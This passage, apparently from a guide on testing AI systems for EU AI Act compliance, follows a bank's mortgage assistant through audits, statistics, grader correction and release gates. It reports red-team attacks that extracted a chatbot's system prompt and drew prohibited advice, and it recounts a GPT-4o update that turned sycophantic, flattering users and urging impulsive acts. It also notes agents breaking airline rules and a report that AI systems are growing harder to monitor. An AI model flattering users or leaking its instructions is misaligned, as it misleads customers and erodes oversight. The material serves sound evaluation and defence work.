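Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two company systems that lawyers and engineers had also audited by hand. One is an advisory chatbot, similar to the mortgage assistant, that searches 84,000 documents and answers 12,000 queries a day. It counts as high-risk because it helps assess creditworthiness. The framework reproduced all eight problems that the manual audit had confirmed. The other system writes 3,500 marketing items a day, and the framework reproduced all four manual findings for it.

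The most persuasive finding is that the chatbot made up more answers even though its model had not changed. Its owners rebuilt its document index every week without reassessing the system. After three rebuilds in six weeks, its rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. A check that compares hashes detected the first rebuild.

Two other findings came from testing the chatbot's behaviour. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the system prompt and 8% got prohibited advice. Three of the eight framing measures varied with the customer's implied demographics, and risk framing and recommendation strength varied the most. The remaining five findings concerned missing or inadequate records and procedures. The company didn't log the randomness setting for each answer, had no source for a third of its fine-tuning data, and edited the prompt three times without a compliance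 review. According to the framework, it also reviewed too few answers. Its register of 14 risks omitted the chatbot's new ability to reason about regulations in several steps.

The marketing system's outputs lacked the machine-readable mark that the Act requires on generated content. Its owners had no record of what was over- or under-represented in its training copy, and its product descriptions varied with demographics. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful text but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. Paul and Nandy classed the system as limited-risk, so only the missing mark would be a breach. The other three findings rest on articles that apply only to high-risk systems.

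The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours of work and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the program had flagged, so faster evidence collection could save at most another four. The full set of tests adds about 45 minutes to the release process, 32 of them for robustness. Paul and Nandy don't report how long they took to write the criteria and fit them to the chatbot. If that took 216 hours, saving 54 hours on each quarterly audit would make up for it in a year.

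The score of twelve out of twelve is limited evidence that the framework works, because it was measured only against the manual audit's list and doesn't count problems the human auditors overlooked. The study also doesn't report false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have earned the same score. Paul and Nandy don't say whether they finished writing the criteria before they saw the manual findings. A better trial would settle the criteria first, use many more systems, plant known faults in some of them, and count both misses and false alarms.

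The robustness finding is also hard to check. Paul and Nandy report that both attack success rates "exceeded" the threshold, but their rule sets a minimum for the share of attacks the system resists. Those shares would be 77% and 92%, and the paper doesn't give the threshold's value. The company had done no adversarial testing before, so no such testing supported any baseline it had claimed.

The finding on human review depends on what "detect" means. Staff checked 50 of the 12,000 daily answers. According to the framework, this was far fewer than they needed to detect a 5% quality deviation with 95% confidence. If 5% of answers are defective, a random sample of 50 includes at least one defective answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A sample of 59 raises that to 95%, so by this definition the company was nine answers short. Estimating the share of defective answers to within five percentage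 points could take up to about 385 answers, and 50 is far too few for that. A criterion that a program enforces has to specify whether the sample must be large enough to include a defective answer or to estimate the share of them.

Paul and Nandy wrote with the August 2026 deadline in mind, but the EU has since postponed it. The delayed technical standards may eventually set some of the numbers that companies now have to choose themselves.

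### Tools that check the description

Other tools check a system's documentation against the rules without querying the system itself. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes one that uses a language model to check a written description of the system against five policies, including the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and Colorado's AI Act. The check takes under two minutes and costs about $3. Twelve practitioners took an average of 28 minutes to fill in the description. The tool's ratings of how seriously a system violated a rule had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the expert consensus, where 1 means identical rankings. That is good enough to show a team where to look, but not to determine whether the system complies.

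Yang and colleagues also reviewed ten commercial platforms. Some, such as Credo AI, give users a separate questionnaire for each law. Others, such as Vanta, scan code or system data, so they can't help until a team has built something. VerifyWise charged $799 a month and Collibra $170,000 a year.

A bank could use a tool like PASTA at intake, when there is only a proposal to examine. After release, a system's description can go out of date without anyone noticing. The advisory chatbot's rate of made-up answers more than doubled, but its owners never updated its fact sheet, so a tool that read only the fact sheet would have missed the increase.

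### Duties that resist conversion

Paul and Nandy leave several of the AI Act's duties out of their framework. They assume someone has already decided whether the system is high-risk, because that is a legal judgement. A program can at most alert a lawyer when the prompt changes in a way that might affect that decision, such as when someone adds an instruction to tell customers whether they qualify for a loan.

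They also leave out organisational duties such as quality management, registration and formal conformity assessment. Parts of these would be easy to automate. A program can confirm that a named manager approved a release, but not that the manager read the evidence or had the authority to refuse. It can count the entries in a risk register, but a long register can still omit something important, as the chatbot's did with 14 entries.

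A NIST outline for a testing standard also distinguishes criteria that certain methods cannot check even in principle from those that are testable in theory but infeasible to test in practice. The bank could in theory find out whether borrowers who used the assistant chose better mortgages than those who didn't, but it would have to wait years for the answer.

Words such as "appropriate" are the hardest to test, because a program can check them only after someone replaces them with a number. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act, nor NIST's risk framework, nor China's rules on generative AI prescribe a specific benchmark. Paul and Nandy argue that a pass-or-fail decision needs a threshold anyway. An auditor who accepts a 92% pass rate has applied a threshold without writing it down. Writing it down lets others challenge it and lets the company change it when courts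 or standards bodies settle on a different one.

A lawyer could reply that legislators deliberately chose an open word so that its meaning could vary with the use and become stricter as the state of the art advances. A single pass rate also gives the same weight to a leaked system prompt and to advice that costs a borrower thousands. A company that sets its own threshold has an incentive to choose one it can meet. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, adds that a passing score can create misplaced confidence. Paul and Nandy largely accept this point and warn that a pass certifies only that the system met the program's criteria at the thresholds it was given.

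The bank can address some of these objections by setting a separate limit for each kind of failure and reviewing the limits every year. The conflict of interest is harder to remove because it comes from who chooses the floor. Someone outside the mortgage team should at least approve it, and the bank should record the result as its own reading of the law, which a regulator or court may reject.

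## What a test result says about behaviour in use

A pass rate describes how the assistant did on the questions the bank's staff chose. Customers will ask other questions, and the answers they get may be worse because the test score was high by luck, the grader made mistakes, or the test left something out. Statisticians have good methods for estimating the effects of luck and grader error, but finding out what the test left out takes other evidence, mostly from live use.

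### How far chance can move a score

Suppose testers ask an early version of the mortgage assistant 200 new questions, once each, and it gets 16 wrong. The observed failure rate is 8%, but another 200 questions of the same kind might have produced 11 failures or 22. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

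The Wilson interval suits pass-or-fail results because it works even when failures are rare. For *n* trials and an observed rate *p*, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence,

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 failures in 200 questions, the centre is 8.8% and the half-width is 3.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 5.0% to 12.6%. At 10,000 questions a day, that is roughly 500 to 1,260 wrong answers daily. Halving the width would take roughly four times as many test questions.

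The bank's Spanish test had only 100 questions, and the criterion allowed two failures. The assistant failed four, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the true failure rate, so the count alone couldn't show that the rate was above 2%. The reviewer settled the question by finding the mistranslated sentence. A pass on a test this small can also be misleading, because an assistant that gets 3% of Spanish answers wrong would pass about 42% of the time.

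A test with no failures at all also leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 independent trials is (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test, set

(1 − r)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 500 × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/500, or 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/n. For the mortgage assistant, 0.6% would be 60 bad answers a day, if live questions resemble the test. The bank would need 30,000 test questions without a failure to lower the limit to one bad answer a day.

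### Repeats and near-duplicates

The bank asks each of its 300 recommendation questions five times and gets 1,500 answers. These contain less information than answers to 1,500 different questions, because an assistant that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. With *m* answers per question, the effective number of answers is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (always the same result). If ρ is 0.5, the 1,500 answers are worth about 500.

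Near-duplicate questions have the same effect. If the 200 questions in the earlier example were ten rewordings each of 20 originals, and ρ were again 0.5, they would give only as much information as about 36 separate questions. The interval around the 8% would run from 2.7% to 21%. The bank's four Spanish failures were a small example, since one bad sentence produced all of them.

How much this matters depends on what the bank wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all possible questions of that kind. If lawyers give the bank 40 questions that the assistant must get right, benchmark accuracy is the right measure, and asking each question many times removes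 most of the uncertainty. To predict how the assistant will answer customers, the bank needs generalised accuracy, which is less certain because the testers could have picked other questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, which statisticians in other fields have long used. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

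ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − d

where P is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the AI system's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread from the results. The researchers tried the method on simulated data and on 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks. It gave much the same accuracy figures as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. In exchange, the analyst has to accept more assumptions, only some of which the data can check.

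The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on tasks about reading simple tables and on tasks about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table tasks, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the logic tasks, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. If the mortgage assistant's failures followed the first pattern, the developers could look for a faulty document behind each question the assistant tended to get wrong. The second pattern would give them fewer clues to the cause.

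Repeating a test too few times can also mislead. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@𝑘* that a popular score, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, often gives unstable rankings when the attempts are few. They recommend estimating each model's underlying chance of success and reporting a range around the estimate. Even with stable rankings, the score would suit the bank badly, because a customer who gets a wrong answer doesn't benefit from a right one the assistant would have given on another try.

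### Comparing two versions, twenty times over

Before a release, the bank mostly wants to know whether the new version is worse than the current one. Suppose the current version gets 372 of 400 questions right and the new one 384. If each had answered its own random set of questions, equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time.

But both versions answered the same 400 questions, so testers can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose the new version got 16 questions right that the old one got wrong, and got 4 wrong that the old one got right. If the versions were equally good, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only 1.2% of the time. The paired comparison gives stronger evidence from the same answers, and it identifies four new failures for the developers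 to read. Some of those may be ordinary variation between runs, which the developers can check by asking both versions each question several more times.

A release may go through 20 such comparisons, one for each risk, and false alarms add up as they do with the eight measures of bias described earlier. If the tests are independent and each uses the usual 5% level, a harmless release has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of raising no alarm. The bank would see at least one false alarm in the other 64% of harmless releases, and its staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms, including real ones.

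The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and require each comparison to reach the 0.25% level. This holds the overall false-alarm rate to about 5%, but it misses more real faults, and in a safety test a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. The bank could instead rerun any failed comparison on fresh questions and hold the release only if it fails again. If there are no real faults, the chance that at least one of the 20 comparisons fails twice is about 5%. But if each run has an 80% chance of catching a real fault, both runs will catch it only 64% of the time, so the second set of questions should be larger than the first.

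### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These calculations assume that the grader is right. The bank's model-based grader will miss some bad answers and flag some good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. If *t* is the true failure rate, the grader will flag

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

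The first part counts the bad answers it catches and the second the good ones it wrongly flags. Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease counts for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models. If the grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity and flags 5% of answers, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 3.8%.

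In a day's 10,000 answers, about 385 would be bad. The grader would flag 308 of these and miss 77, and it would also flag 192 good answers. It would flag about 2% of the answers even from a perfect assistant. On the bank's 300 recommendation questions, that is about six flags even if the testers ask each question only once. The criterion allows three failures, so the advisers need to remove the false alarms before anyone applies it.

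The bank can estimate its grader's sensitivity and specificity only by having people label some answers, and a small set of labels adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They simulated a grader that accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. For most values of the true accuracy, intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

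Suppose the bank's advisers label 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, and the grader then scores answers to 1,500 separate questions. The formula behind Lee and colleagues' interval gives a margin of about 3.7 percentage points either side of the 3.8%. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity, because 100 good answers are too few to tell 98% from 95%. If the advisers labelled 1,000 good answers, the margin would shrink to about 1.8 points.

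The bank might do better without the grader. Advisers who labelled 200 random answers would estimate the failure rate to within about 2.7 points, which is more precise than an estimate using the grader and the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of the seven graders they tried, even after correction. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a grader did improve on human labels alone. By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both to be worth using for these estimates when half the answers are bad, and about 96% when only 5% are.

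A correction can also go wrong when the bank reuses it for a new version of the assistant. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 4% to 5%, but the new version recommends products more subtly, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The grader would flag 5.1% of the old version's answers and 4.4% of the new version's. The new version would look better even though it fails more often, and applying the old correction would widen the apparent gap.

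Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He scored each grader by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which gives 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two graders marked two small models' answers to mathematics and biology questions, and the graders' scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. In biology, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that applied the same correction to both models then ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model before assuming that one correction fits both.

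Another method starts with human labels on a random sample and uses the grader only to adjust for how that sample differs from the rest. Fiedler found it steadier when the grader was weak. But Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the labelled answers have a different failure rate from the rest, for example because the advisers labelled equal numbers of good and bad answers. The bank has to choose its method before it collects the labels.

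### How good are model graders?

Recent model graders agree with people on clear criteria about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests the design of software specifications, a single model grader agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. Taking the majority of nine model verdicts raised agreement to 92.4% with one reviewer and 89.7% with the other.

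A good result on one task may not carry over to the bank. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented software code, the grader caught 93% of the answers that people had labelled as made up, and 89% of its flags were right. But about a third of the 138 answers in that check were made up. If only 4% of answers were bad, about 42% of the grader's flags would be right, given the specificity of about 95% that the published figures imply. The researchers also re-examined every answer on which they disagreed with the grader, which may have raised the agreement.

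The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their frequency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test based on human rights, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. For one of the three, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about twenty to one under one set of instructions and by about five to one when the instructions included examples. A bank that used a grader like Fanar unmodified would get scores that made its AI system look better than it is.

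Graders also react to details that shouldn't matter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight graders and found that all of them sometimes changed their verdict when the order of two answers was swapped, but the more accurate ones did so less often. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that no grader was robust on every benchmark, and that graders were more robust on yes-or-no questions than on scores from 1 to 6. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats verdicts that change between runs as a separate problem from bias, and warns that forcing a grader to pick the better of two answers can exaggerate small differences.

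Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes, and *When the Judge Changes* found little gain where errors were correlated. High agreement between graders is therefore a reason for caution. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity, the two graders agreed with each other on 96.3% of answers, while pairs of human annotators, working on a smaller sample, agreed on 90.5% to 93.2%. Both graders and annotators agreed least with human judgements on requests that disguised their purpose. The mortgage assistant's subtle recommendations pose a similar problem, so the bank should check its grader on those separately.

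### Questions the test left out

Adding questions to a test makes its estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when the mix of questions differs from live traffic. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of simple questions wrong and 10% of questions from customers with several loans. If the second kind makes up 5% of the test and 20% of live traffic, the failure rate will be about 1.5% on the test and 2.8% in use. A test ten times as large with the same mix would still give about 1.5%.

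When the bank knows what share of live questions each kind makes up, it can weight the test results to match. This corrects the proportions only among the kinds of question it thought to include. The old chat logs contain few questions about a new subject such as repayment charges, so the 5% rollout will supply the first realistic set. The first customers may still not be typical of the rest, particularly if the bank tries the feature only in the app.

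Benchmarks are often public, so a model may have been trained on the questions and memorized the answers. The bank's withheld questions are safer, but every test sends them to the supplier's computers. The contract should therefore bar the supplier from training on them, and the bank should regularly replace some of them. It then has to run the current version on the new questions too, or it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a change in the assistant or from harder questions.

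In July, NIST (2026) launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on secret data. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with one model's results and three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of datasets and tasks. It warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data. Keeping the test data secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but a genomics score wouldn't help a bank judge how well a model would handle mortgages.

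Monitoring after release can catch some of what a test misses, but this may be getting harder for AI agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-release tests that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

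OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Staff also talked to the model at length, and the company compared it with the existing version in a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

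Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Managers gave more weight to good test results than to a few people's unease, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

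The user comparison was also weak because its measures included the kind of rating the model had been trained on. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped tip the model towards agreeing with people. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on a test that measures approval. The bank would run the same risk if its developers adjusted the assistant to raise customers' satisfaction scores and then used those scores as evidence that its answers were sound.

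The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Close monitoring kept the episode short, but the update had already reached everyone. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but the small user trial had not revealed the problem, so a larger one with the same measurements might not have revealed it either.

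OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the test results are good. This last change matters most, because it could also catch problems that nobody has written a test for. It relies on testers who are willing to object and managers who will delay a product over a concern they can't quantify. The bank could make this easier by asking its reviewers to write down anything that bothers them and requiring the approver to answer in writing.

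NIST's ARIA programme also looks for harms that nobody listed in advance. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how the programme combines ordinary model tests with red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave, and field tests with users in realistic situations. These methods can reveal unexpected harms, but only those that appear during testing. For example, a borrower whom the assistant steers into an unsuitable five-year fixed-rate deal may not regret it for two years.

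### Agents and long tasks

The proposed repayment calculator would make the assistant more like an agent, because the assistant would have to look up a balance, find the right fee schedule, apply the correct rate and report the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and errors can't be corrected, a five-step task succeeds 95% of the time and a fifty-step task only 61%. The assistant could therefore get excellent results when each step is tested separately and still often fail at whole tasks.

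An average over whole tasks can also mislead. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. One always fails the same 20 tasks, so the bank can send those to staff. The other has a 20% chance of failing any task on any attempt, so it would complete a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The first agent therefore scores 1 and the second 0.36.

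The Princeton researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

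Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Most handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but on GAIA it was not a noticeably better guide to which tasks had failed. This limits any plan that relies on the agent to pass doubtful cases to a person. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

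The most recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation in every model, which is a concern for a calculator that quotes fees. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide disastrous behaviour that occurs only 1% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent did to reach its result.

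Reliability may not improve in step with accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, but a model can become much more accurate and still fall short of that. The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined their measures, and two benchmarks with one software set-up each are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. The researchers also used a language model to grade safety, so the violation counts may include the grader errors described earlier.

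The test questions were a source of error. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Almost all the agents' confidence scores improved without the faulty tasks.

The Princeton group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but inadequate on its own. The bank could therefore start by having the calculator prepare figures for staff. Running it repeatedly in a copy of the bank's systems would show how often its figures change. Read-only access to balances would prevent the worst accidents, though a wrong quotation could still cost a borrower money. Staff who see hundreds of correct figures in a row may also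 stop checking them.

### Using live answers to check the test

An accurate test result can go out of date. Suppose the mortgage bank's staff rebuild the document store every week, and the share of wrong answers to the same 500 questions rises from 2% to 6% in six weeks. Even if the two runs had used different questions, chance would produce a difference this large far less than 1% of the time. If customers ask 10,000 questions a day and their questions resemble the test, wrong answers would rise from 200 a day to 600.

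The bank could notice this without rerunning the test. If advisers read 50 random live answers a day, the 350 they read in a week would include about 7 wrong ones at the old error rate and 21 at the new one. If they recognised the errors and kept a running count, they would probably see the change within a week or two.

The same kind of sample can show whether the test was a good guide. The assistant got 5 of 400 English questions about charges wrong, or 1.25%. Suppose advisers later read 1,000 random live answers on the subject and find 40 wrong, or 4%. If the true error rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Either something has changed since the test or customers ask questions that the test didn't cover. To help find out which, the advisers can ask the live system the original questions. If it still gets about 1% of them wrong, gaps in the test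 questions are the more likely cause.

Random samples are inefficient for finding individual failures. With the grader described earlier, 100 random answers would contain about four bad ones, while 100 flagged answers would contain about 62. So the advisers should read both kinds and keep the counts separate. The flagged answers give the developers failures to fix, and the random ones give an unbiased estimate of the rate of bad answers. Few of the 77 bad answers a day that the grader misses will appear in either sample. Fewer than one in a hundred unflagged answers is bad, so the advisers would have to read more than a hundred to expect to find one.

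Each confirmed failure can become a new test question, along with a few variations so that the developers don't fix only the original wording. Over the years, though, the test will fill up with old failures and look less like ordinary traffic. An assistant could then score worse on the test while serving customers better. The bank should keep one set of questions to check that old faults haven't returned, and a second set, regularly refreshed from random live questions, to estimate the failure rate.

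Complaints can reveal kinds of harm that neither set covers, but only when customers realise that something went wrong. A borrower who gets a wrong figure for an early repayment charge may find out only when the bank sends the bill. The bank can shorten the delay by comparing the assistant's past answers with the charges that customers later paid. It would still miss people who decided not to move house because the figure they read was too high.

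## How the release gate works and when old results can be reused

When a new version of the mortgage assistant is ready, the bank may have dozens of test results, some from this week and some from earlier releases. Before allowing or holding the version, the release gate has to determine which results the bank's written policy requires. It also has to determine whether each of those results applies to the new version, which is much harder.

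### The gate as a short program

The policy is a file with an entry for each control. The entry for Spanish answers about repayment charges might read:

```
control:         Spanish answers about repayment charges
required for:    medium-risk and high-risk systems
pass if:         at least 98 of 100 answers are correct
depends on:      model, prompt, documents, filter, settings,
                 test questions, grader
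result expires:  after 30 days
signed by:       the testing service
waiver:          by the approver, for at most 14 days
```

For each proposed release, the gate follows these steps:

```
read the current policy and the signed risk classification
for each control required at that risk tier:
    if there is a valid, passing result: go to the next control
    if there is an unexpired waiver and its limits are in place:
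        go to the next control
    otherwise: note the control and the reason
if there are no notes and a manager has approved this exact version:
    release
otherwise:
    hold, and show what is missing
```

The risk staff assign the risk tier, so developers can't shorten the list by calling the assistant low-risk. When the developers first submitted the repayment explanations, this gate would have found 96 correct Spanish answers instead of 98 and no waiver, and held the release. Once the approver signed the waiver and the developers tested the routing to staff, the same program would have allowed the release.

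Engineers call this approach policy as code. A common tool is Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that receives facts from other software and returns a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a typical rule lists conditions that must all be true, and that the program records the reasons for any refusal. Staff can keep the rules under version control and test them like other software. If someone lowers a threshold from 98 to 95, the change appears as an edited line with a name and a date. The bank still has to prevent developers from approving such edits themselves.

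The gate checks each control separately because an average could hide a serious failure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed global standard, follows aviation and nuclear regulators, who treat failure in one critical category as enough to refuse permission. Where human safety, critical infrastructure or national security is at stake, it also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to exceed the threshold. The mortgage assistant scored above the bank's 98% threshold, with 395 correct English answers out of 400, but the lower end of the Wilson interval for that score is 97.1%. Under the stricter rule, the assistant would need at least 398 correct answers, or a similar score on a larger test.

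### What happens when the gate can't decide

Sometimes the gate can't complete its checks because a record is missing, the policy file is unreadable or a program has crashed. In these cases, a gate that fails closed holds the release, while one that fails open lets it through, which looks the same from the outside as a pass.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that records what AI agents do so that people can replay and audit it. The software uses OPA for policy checks. If OPA isn't installed, it prints a warning and allows every request, so that developers can still work on their own machines. However, it blocks a single person from moving something straight into production until OPA is installed, because an automatic "allow" doesn't count as an explicit one. Regulated users are supposed to treat the warning as a configuration error, but a bank could easily overlook one line in a log.

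Rules can also leave gaps. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that specifies which of an AI agent's actions to allow, refuse or pass to a person. In an example for a retail bank's payments agent, one rule allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to known payees. Another sends staff any risky payment and any first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee. A third refuses payments when the customer has failed identity checks or the recipient is under sanctions. None of these three rules covers a low-risk payment of 5,000 to a known payee. The paper prints only some of the card's rules, so another may cover this case, but any such system needs a default for cases that nobody foresaw, and sending them to staff is safer than allowing them.

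A gate that fails closed can delay an urgent repair, so the bank should decide in advance who can release a fix when the gate is down. It might require two named managers to sign, and the developers to run the missing tests within a day.

### Approvals, waivers and rollback

A manager's approval should include the hash of the configuration the manager reviewed. If a developer later edits the prompt, the hashes no longer match and the gate requires approval again. Mavračić applies the same principle to the rules, so any change to a policy card creates a new version that needs fresh approval.

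Policy cards also provide a useful format for waivers. Each exception must name an approver, give a justification and state how long it lasts. One example lets remote clinics override a medical triage assistant's rules for 12 hours if two people approve. But the format accepts any whole number of days or years, so a 99-year waiver would be valid. The bank therefore has to set its own maximum, as its policy does with a 14-day limit.

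A gate that runs only at release won't detect a waiver that expires later. Suppose the translators are late and the Spanish answers still fail on the fifteenth day. If the routing to staff then switches off, customers will start getting answers that failed the test. The routing should stay on until the Spanish answers pass, and the bank should run the gate's checks on the live system every day so that someone has to deal with the expired waiver.

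Rollback also needs its own rule. When staff find a serious fault, they want to restore the previous version within minutes, but some of its test results may have expired or the policy may have changed since its release. The gate would then block the safer version while the faulty one stayed live. The bank could let operations staff restore the last approved configuration immediately and require the tests afterwards.

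The bank can't always restore every part of an earlier version. If new repayment charges took effect last week, restoring the old documents would give customers outdated figures. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. Restoring only the old prompt would create an untested combination of prompt, documents and model. The bank should therefore test a fallback before each release. If no earlier version would be safe, the fallback can simply be to send all questions about repayment charges to staff.

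### Which changes call for a retest

The "depends on" line in each policy entry determines which tests a change triggers. For the mortgage assistant, the result might look like this:

| What changed | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Reruns every test that puts questions to the assistant |
| Fee schedule in the document store | Has a lawyer check the new document, then reruns the tests on repayment charges in both languages |
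| Branch opening hours in the document store | Reruns a short set of general questions |
| Model | Reruns everything and has advisers check the grader against the new model's answers |
| Company that hosts the same model | Reruns every test that puts questions to the assistant and reviews the contract and data protection terms |
| Grader or test questions | Runs the new test on both the current version and the proposed one |
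| What the assistant may do | Classifies the risk again, which may add controls |

The bank can't calculate a hash for a model it rents. It has only the supplier's version name, and the supplier might change the servers or compress the model without changing that name. Expiry dates therefore matter more for rented models. A 30-day limit prevents the bank from approving a release based on results more than a month old. The bank can also require the supplier to announce changes, and ask the live assistant the same 50 questions every morning to detect unannounced ones.

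Reusing old results saves less for a chatbot than for many other systems. Most tests send questions to the whole assistant, so changing the prompt invalidates nearly all the old results. The bank can still reuse a lawyer's review of documents that haven't changed or a security scan of unchanged code. The full test suite in Paul and Nandy's study of compliance pipelines added only 45 minutes to a release. If the bank's tests are that quick, it should rerun them all and reuse only the results of work that takes up people's time.

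### When an old result still counts

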